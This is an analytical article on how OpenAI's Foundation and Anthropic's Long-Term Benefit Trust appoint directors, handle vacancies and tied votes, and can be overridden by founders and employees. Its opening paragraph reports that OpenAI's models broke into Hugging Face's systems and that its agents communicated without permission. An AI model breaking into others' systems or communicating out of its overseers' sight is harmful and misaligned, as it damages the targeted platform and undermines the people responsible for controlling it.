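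In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's investigation. OpenAI had noticed in May that its agents were communicating without permission, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. If nobody did, the failure was partly due to a lack of information, and a more independent board might have missed the warning too, but the critics' case would be much stronger if the committee knew and did nothing.

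### What happens if the Foundation's board ties

The California memorandum, Delaware's summary of its own agreement, and Not For Private Gain's point-by-point comparison of the two agreements do not mention a rule for resolving a tied vote on the Foundation's board. The election rules in the nonprofit's 2017 bylaws give nobody a casting vote. OpenAI may have added a tie-breaker to later bylaws.

If the Foundation and OpenAI Group cannot agree on what staff or resources the company must provide, the California memorandum gives the decision to the Foundation's board. This provision does not help when the Foundation's own directors are evenly divided.

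Eleven directors cannot split evenly if all of them vote. One resignation, absence or recusal for a conflict of interest would leave ten voters. Recusal is a realistic possibility because six of the directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A five-to-five tie would then prevent the board from filling an empty seat at OpenAI Group or removing one of the company's directors.

In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), Musk's lawyers said they would seek a court order removing Altman from the nonprofit's board and both him and Brockman as officers of the company. They argued that courts commonly remove leaders who fail to protect a charity's mission. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, and Altman was still on both boards in September 2026. Even if the claim had succeeded, it would only have created a vacancy, and the remaining Foundation directors would have had to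 agree on who should fill it.

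## How Anthropic's trust and its founders divide the board seats

At OpenAI, the Foundation's directors fill every seat on the company's board, so a tie among them can stop all appointments. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the company's seven co-founders have enough votes to choose the other three. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq under these rules on November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

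### The route to a majority

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, its board had five seats. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust's Class T stock would let the trustees elect one director at first, then two and eventually three. Each increase depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation sets when the trust gains its third and final seat. Under the clause quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that would happen on May 24, 2027, or "eight months following the date on which the Board of Directors determines" that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

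Anthropic met the funding condition first. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a data vendor's summary of the company's funding, puts the total at about $1.55 billion by the end of May 2023. A round announced on March 28, 2024 added $5.5 billion, taking the total past $7 billion. If the board made its determination then, the trust could elect a majority from late November 2024.

The clause left the board some control over the timing, because the eight months began only when the directors determined that Anthropic had raised enough money. The trust had elected at most one of those directors. A board that wanted to keep its majority could have delayed the determination, but only until the fixed date in 2027.

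### Four appointments in two years

The trust elected Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. On February 13, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Chris Liddell had joined the board. He is a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors and was deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed on April 14. Anthropic said his appointment gave the directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board.

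| Date | Change | Trust-elected directors | Other directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 2 | 3 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic did not say in its announcement about Liddell who had appointed him. A majority of the seven directors is four, but Anthropic had publicly attributed only three appointments to the trust, as R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out.

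In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) inferred by elimination that Liddell was one of the four directors elected by the trust. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders, investors whose shares carry special rights, had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. If this is right, outsiders had no way to know in February that the trust had just elected its third director.

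### Why the trust took so long

The trust could probably have elected a majority of the board from late November 2024. It had one on April 14, 2026, between 16 and 17 months later.

For the first six of those months, the trust could use its rights without replacing anyone. Anthropic listed only four directors in 2024, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, so one of the five seats was apparently empty until Hastings took it.

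After Hastings joined, all five board seats were filled. A third trust-elected director would have had to replace one of the Amodeis or Razavi unless Anthropic added seats. It did, and the board grew to seven by April 2026. This let all the sitting directors stay, but the trust then needed four directors for a majority instead of three.

Critics can read the delay as a sign that the trust is weak and that its trustees deferred to executives who were in no hurry to lose their majority. The trustees left two of their three rights unused for about six months, and one of those two for another nine months. During that time, directors the trust had not chosen outnumbered those it had, first by three to one and then by three to two.

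There is also a more benign explanation. The phase-in set the earliest date on which the trustees could elect each director, but no deadline. A search can take months, especially if a candidate must first sell shares in a competitor or leave another post. The trust was also short of people, since two trustees had left by April 2024, leaving three. The majority still arrived more than a year before the fixed date of May 2027.

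These reasons explain a six-month gap more easily than a 16-month one. Still, there is no public evidence that Anthropic's executives talked the trustees out of appointing a candidate. The trustees deliberate in private, so outsiders cannot tell from the dates alone whether they were deferring to executives or searching carefully.

The trust kept its rights despite the delay, whereas a bloc on a self-perpetuating board that lets its opponents fill a seat may never get another chance to fill it. Anthropic's other directors had no vote on the trust's appointments, so the trustees could have used any rights they had left at any time if they had come to distrust the executives. But directors who joined during a dispute would have known little about the company.

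### A majority that lasted a few weeks

Kreps resigned in May 2026. Presumably he had a conflict of interest, according to loops. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organization chart last updated on May 18, still listed him as a director. If the chart was current, the trust's directors held a majority for only about five to seven weeks. After he resigned, they held three of the six occupied seats.

The trustees had not replaced Kreps by October 7, more than four months later. No new director appears in Anthropic's *Announcements* between October 26, when the company filed to go public, and November 10, when it began presenting the share offering to investors. The seat may therefore still have been empty when trading began. The Tech Portal's figure of four directors out of seven is the number of seats the trust is entitled to fill, and doesn't show that all four were filled.

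Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the trust really elects a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027, and answered "Kinda." A plain yes would be misleading, as the events of May 2026 show. The trust has the right to elect a majority and has used it, but the directors it elected have made up a majority of those in office only briefly.

### Who votes for which seats after the listing

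Before the listing, the trust elected four directors, the common shareholders two and the preferred shareholders one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US financial regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes only two groups of directors. The trust elects the Class T directors, and shareholders voting on general matters elect the rest.

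The S-1 describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" board, which includes empty seats. If one of the trust's four seats is vacant, the trust still has a majority of the authorized seats, but its directors are only half of those in office.

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, with different votes on directors:

| Class | Main holders | Trust's seats | Other seats |
|---|---|---|---|
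| T | The trust | Elects and removes directors | No vote |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | No vote | 50.1% of the vote |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | No vote | 49.9% of the vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No vote | No vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters | Votes only on certain limited matters |

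Class F consists of a single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic sells. If Founder LLC supports three candidates and every other shareholder supports three different ones, Founder LLC's candidates win all three seats by 50.1% to 49.9%.

Public investors have even less influence than the table suggests, because the founders also own Class A shares. The seven founders hold about 1.7 billion of them, according to Financial Express, including some stock options and shares they can vote on other people's behalf.

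Under the new structure, preferred shareholders lost the seat they had filled on their own. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, but neither has a board seat to fill. The founders gained the most, since they can now decide who holds all three seats outside the trust's control.

### How the founders use their vote

Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. They could elect three of Anthropic's directors even if the other three founders and every public shareholder disagreed.

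Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the seven founders' votes. If they still occupy two of the three general seats, four of the other five founders could replace either of them on the board. Removing Dario Amodei as a director would not end his job as chief executive, because the board would have to do that.

A group of seven cannot split evenly if everyone votes, but a group of six can. If one founder left and the others divided three to three, Founder LLC might be unable to decide how to vote, unless its own rules include a tie-breaker. The effect would then depend on whether it attended the shareholders' meeting:

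- If Founder LLC attended but abstained, the Class A shareholders would decide the election with their 49.9%.
- If it stayed away, the Class A shareholders would fall just short of Delaware's default quorum for shareholder meetings, which is a majority of the votes. The current directors would then stay in office.

A founder bloc happy with the current directors would have a reason to keep Founder LLC away from the meeting, much as a bloc of directors can gain from a boycott. Anthropic could prevent this by setting a lower quorum.

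### Nominations and longer terms

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors oversee nominations to its board, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters report on the S-1 carried by KSL. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. The audit and pay committees still consist entirely of independent directors.

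The company president's place on the committee changes little for the three general seats, because she and the other founders can already decide those elections. It would matter more if the committee also suggested candidates to the trustees, because she would then help choose names for the seats that are supposed to be outside management's control. The trustees would still make the final decision, but they might find it hard to match the committee's staff and contacts.

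The founders' control of the general seats is temporary. KSL reported that once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size. Directors will serve three-year terms, with one group's terms ending each year.

Staggered terms slow a takeover. If the three general seats were spread across the three groups, shareholders could fill only one a year and would need three annual elections to replace all three directors. By default, removing a director early would require cause.

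Vacancies would also matter more under this system. By default, a director who fills an empty seat on a staggered board serves until that group's next election, which could be almost three years away, while shareholders can replace a director on an annually elected board within about a year. Large American companies have mostly moved to annual elections this century, partly because they make directors more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic plans to switch to a staggered board once the founders can no longer protect the board from unwelcome investors.

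### Who fills an empty Class T seat

The trust's power to elect and remove Class T directors does not settle who fills a seat that becomes vacant between elections. If Anthropic's charter and bylaws leave the matter to Delaware's default rule, the remaining Class T directors can fill the seat by majority vote. Under that rule, two of the three Class T directors who remained after Kreps left could have chosen his successor. loops assumes that the trust fills such vacancies, which would better fit the purpose of Class T stock.

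These two rules may produce similar results. Neither gives a vote to the directors the founders elect. If the Class T directors chose someone the trustees disliked, the trustees could remove that person and elect someone else. The default rule would help if the trustees were slow or divided, because the Class T directors could fill the seat without them.

The default rule for filling vacancies is less clear for the other three seats. Founder LLC and the Class A shareholders vote on these together, so Delaware law may treat them as seats elected by shareholders generally. If so, a majority of all the directors in office could fill a vacancy. If one of these seats were empty and all the trust's seats were filled, the four Class T directors would be a majority of the six in office and could fill it on their own. Founder LLC could replace that director at the next annual election, so the trust's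 side would gain the seat only temporarily. Anthropic could rule this out in its charter or bylaws.

### What a vacancy does to a seven-seat board

When the board is full, it has four Class T directors and three others. The next table shows what happens when seats fall empty, if every director in office votes and decisions need a majority:

| Seats filled | Class T–others | Votes needed | If each side votes together | If one Class T director joins the others |
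|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4–3 | 4 | Class T directors win | The others win 4–3 |
| One general seat empty | 4–2 | 4 | Class T directors win | Tied 3–3 |
| One Class T seat empty | 3–3 | 4 | Tied | The others win 4–2 |
| Two Class T seats empty | 2–3 | 3 | The others win | The others win 4–1 |

The trust needs all its seats filled to keep its majority. If it loses one director, it is tied with the founders' three directors, and if it loses two, the founders' side has the majority. A vacancy in one of the founders' general seats matters less because their directors are already outnumbered. They would only need more votes from the Class T directors to win.

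The certificate in force before the listing gave the chief executive an extra vote to break board ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, a 3–3 split usually goes the way Dario Amodei votes. The trustees' delay in replacing Kreps could therefore have left their own directors outvoted whenever the two sides disagreed.

Another rule would have limited the trust's directors even when all four were in office. Under earlier versions of the certificate, certain matters listed in a private agreement with investors could require approval from either the preferred shareholders' director or at least 61% of the directors in office. Four of seven is 57%, so the trust's directors would have needed a fifth vote. According to loops, the certificate in force in early October 2026 no longer contained the 61% rule, but loops thinks the private agreement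 probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

### Why the two sides need not agree on candidates

Unlike on a self-perpetuating board, a 3–3 split on Anthropic's board cannot keep a Class T seat empty unless the company's rules let the whole board fill it. The trustees can elect a fourth director even if every founder-elected director objects, but they cannot block the founders' candidates.

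Separate elections also remove much of the reason to fight over each candidate. When sitting directors choose new ones, whoever wins the first seat can gain control of all the later ones. At Anthropic, a new director does not change who elects the next, because each side elects a fixed number of seats. The founders have no vote with which to delay the trust's appointments, and they would gain little from holding out for a better deal.

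The two sides can still disagree about any other board matter. The trustees could split over a candidate, and so could the founders in Founder LLC. A group that can elect directors on its own may also fail to act, as the trust did for months after Kreps resigned.

The trustees may not be completely free to choose directors. The certificate refers to a separate Voting Agreement, which the trust appears to have signed. Anthropic had not published the agreement by early October 2026, and loops suggests that it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the company or its investors may have more influence over the Class T seats than the division of votes implies.

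### Class T directors are not a bloc

The table counts the trust's directors as voting together, but nothing obliges them to, and the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. Once elected, a Class T director owes the same duties to Anthropic as the other directors. Directors with these duties may disagree about whether to delay a model or replace an executive.

Most of the directors the trust has chosen became known as senior executives. None came to the board from AI safety research, the kind of expertise that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reportedly wanted on OpenAI's board in 2023. In Narasimhan's case, Anthropic emphasizes his experience bringing more than 35 new medicines to market in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to deciding whether a product is safe to release. But executives may be inclined to trust another chief executive's judgment, so four Class T seats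 do not guarantee four votes against management.

The trust's directors hold some important roles. In October 2026 Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings was the lead independent director. If Liddell is the trust's appointee, both committee members were directors elected by the trust. The founders' directors still vote when a safety question goes to the full board.

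According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss CEO Dario Amodei itself because it can only elect and remove Class T directors. Dismissal by the board would take four votes if all seven directors attended and the usual majority rule applied. The four Class T directors could provide those votes, but if one refused, the other three would need the vote of a director elected by the founders.

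The trustees could respond by removing the director who refused and electing someone more willing. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they do not sit on the company's board, so they would not be voting on themselves or their colleagues. They would have to fill the seat immediately, because with only three Class T directors in office they would again be one vote short.

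## Vacancies, ties and overrides in Anthropic's trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a Class T director whether or not the rest of the board approves. But they choose their own successors, so the trust can have vacancies and tied votes of its own. A vacancy among the trustees can matter more than one on the company's board, because the trustees fill four of the seven board seats.

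### How the trust chooses its members

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. When the trustees appoint someone now, they must consult the company and consider its views, according to Morley and colleagues. The company has no veto, but if the trustees were divided over a candidate, the chief executive's opinion might persuade one side to give way.

The one-year terms let trustees regularly reassess one another, but they have not led to yearly turnover. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, two of the first five trustees, served until January 2026, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served from the start. In a dispute, a majority could decline to renew an opponent's term.

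Morley and colleagues do not explain what happens if the trustees split evenly over a renewal. Unless trustees stay on after their terms expire, as company directors do, a tied vote could leave the trust with another vacancy.

### Almost three years below full strength

The trust had five members only in 2023. Jason Matheny, who ran the policy research institute RAND, left that December to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's work. Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at a US government institute. The trust had not replaced either man when LessWrong users discussed *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later in 2024.

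In 2025, Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, as the next trustee. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July.

Cuéllar was still a trustee when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment. He left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer, according to Weinberg and Pau (2026), *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. On October 21, CNA reported that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, had joined the trust. He filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which names Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as the other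 trustees.

| Date | Change | Trustees in office | Empty places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic appoints Matheny, Christiano, Bahl, Robinson and Shah | 5 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 1 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 | 2 |
| 2025 | Fontaine joins | 4 | 1 |
| January 2026 | Bahl and Robinson leave, Cuéllar joins | 3 | 2 |
| July 2026 | Bernanke joins | 4 | 1 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 | 2 |
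| October 21, 2026 | Stubbs joins | 4 | 1 |

By the time Stubbs joined, the trust had been short of members for about 34 months, and it had only three members for at least 15 of those months. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, each of the three vacant seats on their board had been empty for less than a year.

It is unclear whether anyone has filled the fifth trustee seat since October. In November, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported from the company's revised prospectus that the trust is "intended to have five independent trustees", but that is the planned number, not necessarily the current one. If the seat was still empty when Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, the trust had been operating with fewer than five trustees for about 35 months.

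No public evidence shows that disagreement among the trustees caused these gaps. Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar left because of other work, and the trustees have agreed on four new members since 2025. Candidates are also hard to find. They need relevant expertise but can have no financial stake in Anthropic, and people who know the field well are likely to take jobs that conflict with the role. Unfilled seats still leave a board short of votes, whether the cause is slow recruitment or disagreement.

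The shortage of trustees also concentrated power. The trust had three members in April 2026, when it elected Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board and its appointees became a majority there. If the decision needed only a simple majority of trustees, two people could have made it. The trust left Jay Kreps's board seat open for months after he resigned in May, while its own membership rose from three to four and fell back to three.

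Cuéllar's move to the company raises a different concern, that a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a financial reason not to oppose its executives. Weinberg and Pau report that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares. This keeps them from profiting when Anthropic's value rises, but it does not remove the incentive to please a future employer. Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic to working for it in about seven months. Nothing public suggests that this incentive affected him, and in January he had planned to return to Stanford University.

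### What a two-to-two split would do

Four trustees can split two to two. Whether a tie blocks an appointment depends on how many votes an appointment needs, and Morley and colleagues do not give a number. The rule would normally be in the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trustees. That agreement was not public in 2024, when *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined the company's charter.

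In American trust law, a majority of three or more trustees can usually act unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. The Trust Agreement might instead require a majority of all five places, counting the empty ones:

| Trustees in office | Votes needed for a majority of those in office | Votes needed for a majority of all five places |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

With four trustees in office, an appointment takes three votes whether the rule counts only those in office or all five places, so any two trustees can block it. With three in office, two can decide everything if only those in office count, but one can block any appointment if all five places count.

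A two-to-two split would have different effects on different decisions:

- If the trustees split over a new trustee, the fifth place stays empty and the next vote can tie as well.
- If they split over a Class T director, the board seat stays empty, unless Anthropic's rules let the remaining Class T directors fill it.
- If they split over removing a Class T director, that director keeps the seat.

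The first kind of tie would be the hardest to end, because a fifth trustee could settle every later tie, including ties over the next trustees and most of Anthropic's directors. If the trustees had formed two fixed pairs, each pair would have the same reason to reject the other's candidates as the blocs on a board split three to three. The trustees have not shown signs of such a division. At least two of the other three agreed on Stubbs in October, although adding him made a tie possible.

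Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus, describes a rule for deadlock among Anthropic's founders. If the members of Founder LLC cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as Class A shareholders' votes, provided there is a quorum. The article does not mention a similar rule for the trustees.

The trust also has an Administrative Trustee, a Delaware institution, but it is unlikely to break ties. Morley and colleagues describe its powers as narrow and administrative, intended to keep the trust under Delaware law and in Delaware's courts. The Trust Agreement might give the chair a casting vote, in which case Shah could settle a two-to-two split alone. If it does not, a trustee could ask a court for instructions, but judges are generally reluctant to make trustees' choices for them, and choosing the best trustee is mostly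 a matter of judgment.

### Who could change the trust's powers before the listing

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make important changes to the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trust has the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

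The third route is the override, which Morley and colleagues call a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. They say the required supermajority grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

They do not give percentages, but the company's certificate of incorporation did. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, amending the part that protects the trust's Class T stock required one of two shareholder votes. The requirements rose a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority, so the higher ones should have applied from about November 2025. The trust's own shares did not count in the first vote:

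| Shareholder vote | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| All voting shares counted together | 75% | 85% |
| Three groups, each of which had to agree: | | |
| Founders' voting common shares | Majority | 75% |
| Series A shares, from an early funding round | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | Majority | 75% |

The founders could therefore have changed the certificate without reaching 85% overall, provided enough preferred shareholders supported them. Under the higher requirement, however, any two founders could have blocked such a change. Each founder owns a roughly equal stake, so two would have held about 29% of the founders' shares, enough to keep the others below 75%.

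Either way, at least 75% of the board also had to approve. On a seven-member board that means six votes, so two Class T directors could have stopped an amendment. The trustees could have strengthened this protection by removing any Class T director willing to vote for the change, but a trust divided two to two could not have removed anyone.

The board's role conflicts with the 2023 account, in which a shareholder supermajority is enough by itself. Under Delaware law, a board must approve most charter amendments before shareholders vote on them, so shareholders probably could not have changed the certificate alone. The 2023 account may fit the Trust Agreement better than the certificate. The writer who examined the certificate also suggested this, and worried that shareholders might be able to weaken the trust through an agreement the public could not read.

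The writer read another clause as barring Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers while its Class T stock exists, which would seem to make the amendment rules pointless. The writer called this reading "crazy", suspected a misunderstanding and set the clause aside.

### What founders and employees can do now

Anthropic created Class E stock for its employees when it went public. The company says the stock carries no economic rights and lets holders vote "only on certain limited matters". Class E votes do not help elect directors, though employees may also own ordinary shares.

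Overruling the trust seems to be one of those limited matters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This makes Class E much more important than its general description suggests. Public investors have no comparable role in his summary, although they can vote on most other matters.

The 85% threshold comes from the certificate in force in 2024, and it is unclear whether it still applies. If it did, and Anthropic counted votes as it does on ordinary matters, Founder LLC would hold 50.1% of the vote and would need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach 85%. No group could reach the threshold without Founder LLC. But Class E stock would then have no part in the decision, which does not fit Mowshowitz's reading. Either Anthropic replaced the threshold when it listed, or it now uses a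 separate vote in which Class E shares count.

Both versions give the founders a central role, so an outside investor could not remove the trust's powers by buying shares on the Nasdaq, and neither could Amazon or Google. Strategic partners' non-voting shares generally gain votes when sold to an unrelated buyer, but the founders would keep their majority of the ordinary vote.

The founders keep their power only while enough of them remain eligible. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust can keep its Class T stock after that. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust's protection from other shareholders would then depend on the separate rules for amending the Class T stock, which could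 matter more than they do now.

Anthropic has also prepared for the Class T stock to disappear or pass to someone else. The reason given in the filing, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, is to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. But those provisions leave directors so much discretion that they are a much weaker safeguard than having trustees choose the directors.

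### Does the override make the trust weak?

Critics of the trust doubt that it can resist the people it is supposed to check. The trust is meant to act for the public when the company's commercial interests conflict with the public interest. If the founders and employees can take its powers away, trustees may avoid any decision that would provoke them. The override could then restrain the trust even if no one ever used it, and outsiders would see only that the trust never seemed to disagree with management.

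An earlier version of this criticism focused on shareholders. In 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raised the concern that the right of the company and some shareholders to enforce the trust gave them "a straightforward way" to subvert it. The writer later reported hearing from an independent person that this right is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules. The writer had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious, but tentatively came to think that the voting thresholds were reasonable.

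An override held by founders and employees avoids one weakness of the shareholder version, because investors who want higher profits cannot use it on their own. But the founders include the chief executive, whom the trust's directors may need to dismiss. Employees may not restrain the founders, since most OpenAI employees sided with Altman against the board in 2023. If Anthropic's employees were equally loyal in a similar crisis, the founders could probably count on their votes.

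The case for an override starts from how few people control the trust. In October 2026, four trustees had the right to choose most of Anthropic's directors, and they answered to no voters. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at its listing. If the trustees became incompetent, corrupt or hopelessly divided, the override might be the only way to correct them.

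Courts could do only part of that job. The company or a qualifying group of shareholders can sue trustees who break the trust's terms, but poor judgment may not count as a breach, and a sincere tie probably wouldn't. State attorneys general supervise charities, but the trust operates under Delaware's statute for noncharitable purposes, so their usual powers may not apply. The OpenAI Foundation has no override like Anthropic's, but two attorneys general oversee it.

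This is a good argument for having some override, but it does not show that founders and employees should hold it. The override is most useful when trustees misuse their power, but the same vote also works against trustees who use their power properly but against the founders' wishes, which is when the override is most dangerous. Also requiring the consent of people outside the company, such as a court or an independent panel, would be slower, but they could better distinguish between the two cases.

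Timing gives the trustees some advantage. They could remove Class T directors, elect new ones and have them vote to dismiss the chief executive before the founders organized an employee vote. The founders might still reverse the decision, but they would have to do so openly, after the trustees had explained their reasons. The trustees can act this quickly only if they agree and have candidates ready, so vacancies and ties would remove much of this advantage.

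The trust's directors apparently did not use their votes to block the creation of the Class F share, which is some evidence of how they behave when the founders gain power. Anthropic's board would have had to approve the change to the certificate. If Kreps's seat was still empty then, three of the six directors were the trust's. With all six voting and Dario Amodei's conflict of interest preventing him from using his extra vote, at least one of those three must have agreed. They may have thought that the founders would protect the mission better than public investors would, an argument made in the filing, which calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

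In February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety policy, dropping its commitment to pause AI development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing the company of retreating from its promises. Mint reports that signatories questioned this change among others. The trust cannot veto such a change. Its members can advise against it and replace Class T directors who support it, but there is no public record of what they advised, and they are not known to have removed anyone. They may have agreed with the change, or they may have objected but chosen not to force a confrontation.

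The trustees' backgrounds may matter as much as their formal powers. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields trustees are supposed to have expertise in, but Christiano, the early trustee best known for technical safety research, left in 2024. The four trustees of October 2026 came mainly from global health, national security, economics and physics. Stubbs has written about how AI models can make research harder to reproduce, which is relevant to judging the company's evidence but is a different subject from controlling advanced systems. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". If he is right, trustees with secure powers could still miss a serious safety problem, because they would depend on the company's experts to recognize it.

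Morley and colleagues report that the trustees have a right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse only for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable costs. Trustees also often attend board meetings, according to Weinberg and Pau. They are therefore better placed than outsiders to notice when the company's conduct conflicts with its mission, but a trust with three or four members has fewer people to look for such conflicts.

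## Rules that prevent or break a deadlock over appointments

Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have a rule for breaking a tie over appointing its own members. Companies, charities and public bodies use several such rules, most of which fill seats by removing someone's veto.

To compare them, take the earlier board with nine seats, six directors and two blocs of three. Suppose bloc A consists of the chief executive and two allies, and bloc B of three directors who put the company's mission first. Each bloc has its own candidates for the three empty seats. The directors elect new members, and each appointment takes four votes. B cannot appoint anyone, but it can stop A from filling the seats with its own candidates. If a tie-breaker resolved the deadlock in A's favor, B would be worse off than with the seats empty.

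### An odd number of seats

Many boards have an odd number of seats so that a full board cannot tie, though this is a general practice rather than a proposal for AI developers. The test board has nine seats but is still tied because some of them are vacant.

One departure can undo the protection. If a full board is split 5–4 and one of the four leaves, the majority can fill the seat, but if one of the five leaves, the board is tied at 4–4 and may be unable to replace that director. Cutting the test board from nine seats to seven would not help either, since the same six people would still be voting and would have to agree on the cut.

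A board could instead make the number of voters odd, for example by having its newest director sit out votes on appointments whenever an even number of directors is in office. If the newest director on the test board belongs to B, A wins the first vote by three to two and can then fill the other seats. The rule breaks the deadlock within one meeting, but control of the company depends on who happened to join the board last.

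### A casting vote for the chair

A casting vote is an extra vote that one person, usually the chair, can use to break a tie. Britain's model articles, the default rules for private companies that do not write their own, give one to the chair of a board meeting. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave a similar vote to its chief executive before the company went public.

Suppose the chair of the test board belongs to A. A's first candidate gets three votes, and the chair's casting vote breaks the tie. As in the earlier example, A then has the majority it needs to fill the other two seats without another casting vote. If the chair belongs to B, B can fill all three seats in the same way.

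The blocs would therefore fight over who chairs the board. Directors who split 3–3 over candidates would probably split the same way over a new chair, which could leave the old one in place. The chair's bloc would have little reason to compromise, because it would win every tie. The other bloc could try a boycott, but it is unclear whether that would stop an appointment under Delaware's default rule.

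A narrower casting vote would do less damage. The board could exclude appointments from it, or let the chair use it only to install a temporary director who has no say over the other seats. The temporary director would give the board a seventh person to settle ordinary business, and B would keep its veto over permanent members.

### A weighted founder vote

Some founders have asked for a vote that overrides the rest of the board even when there is no tie. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab. In spring 2025 it was raising about $2 billion in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Information reported, from documents shared with potential investors, that Murati would have one more board vote than all the other directors combined.

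If the other n directors have one vote each, the founder has n + 1. Suppose the chief executive on the test board is a founder with this power. The founder then has six votes to the other directors' five, and can fill all three seats at one meeting even if A's other two members object. The founder would still outvote the other directors on a full board by nine to eight. A tie could occur only if the founder did not vote. Garfinkle (2025) notes in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that Murati may be free to abstain.

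Besides appointments, this power covers acquisition offers, the firing of executives and their pay, according to Palazzolo in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*. Murati could presumably block her own dismissal unless a conflict-of-interest rule kept her from voting. Shareholders might not be able to overrule her, since the founding team would reportedly hold shares with 100 times the usual votes.

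Investors disagreed about the idea when Garfinkle asked them. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures thought it addressed a real problem, since investors tend to gain board seats each time a startup raises money, until they outnumber the founders and independent directors. He had seen the same arrangement in one other deal that month. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought investors might accept it because, if the startup failed, a large company would probably pay enough for Murati's team to cover their investment.

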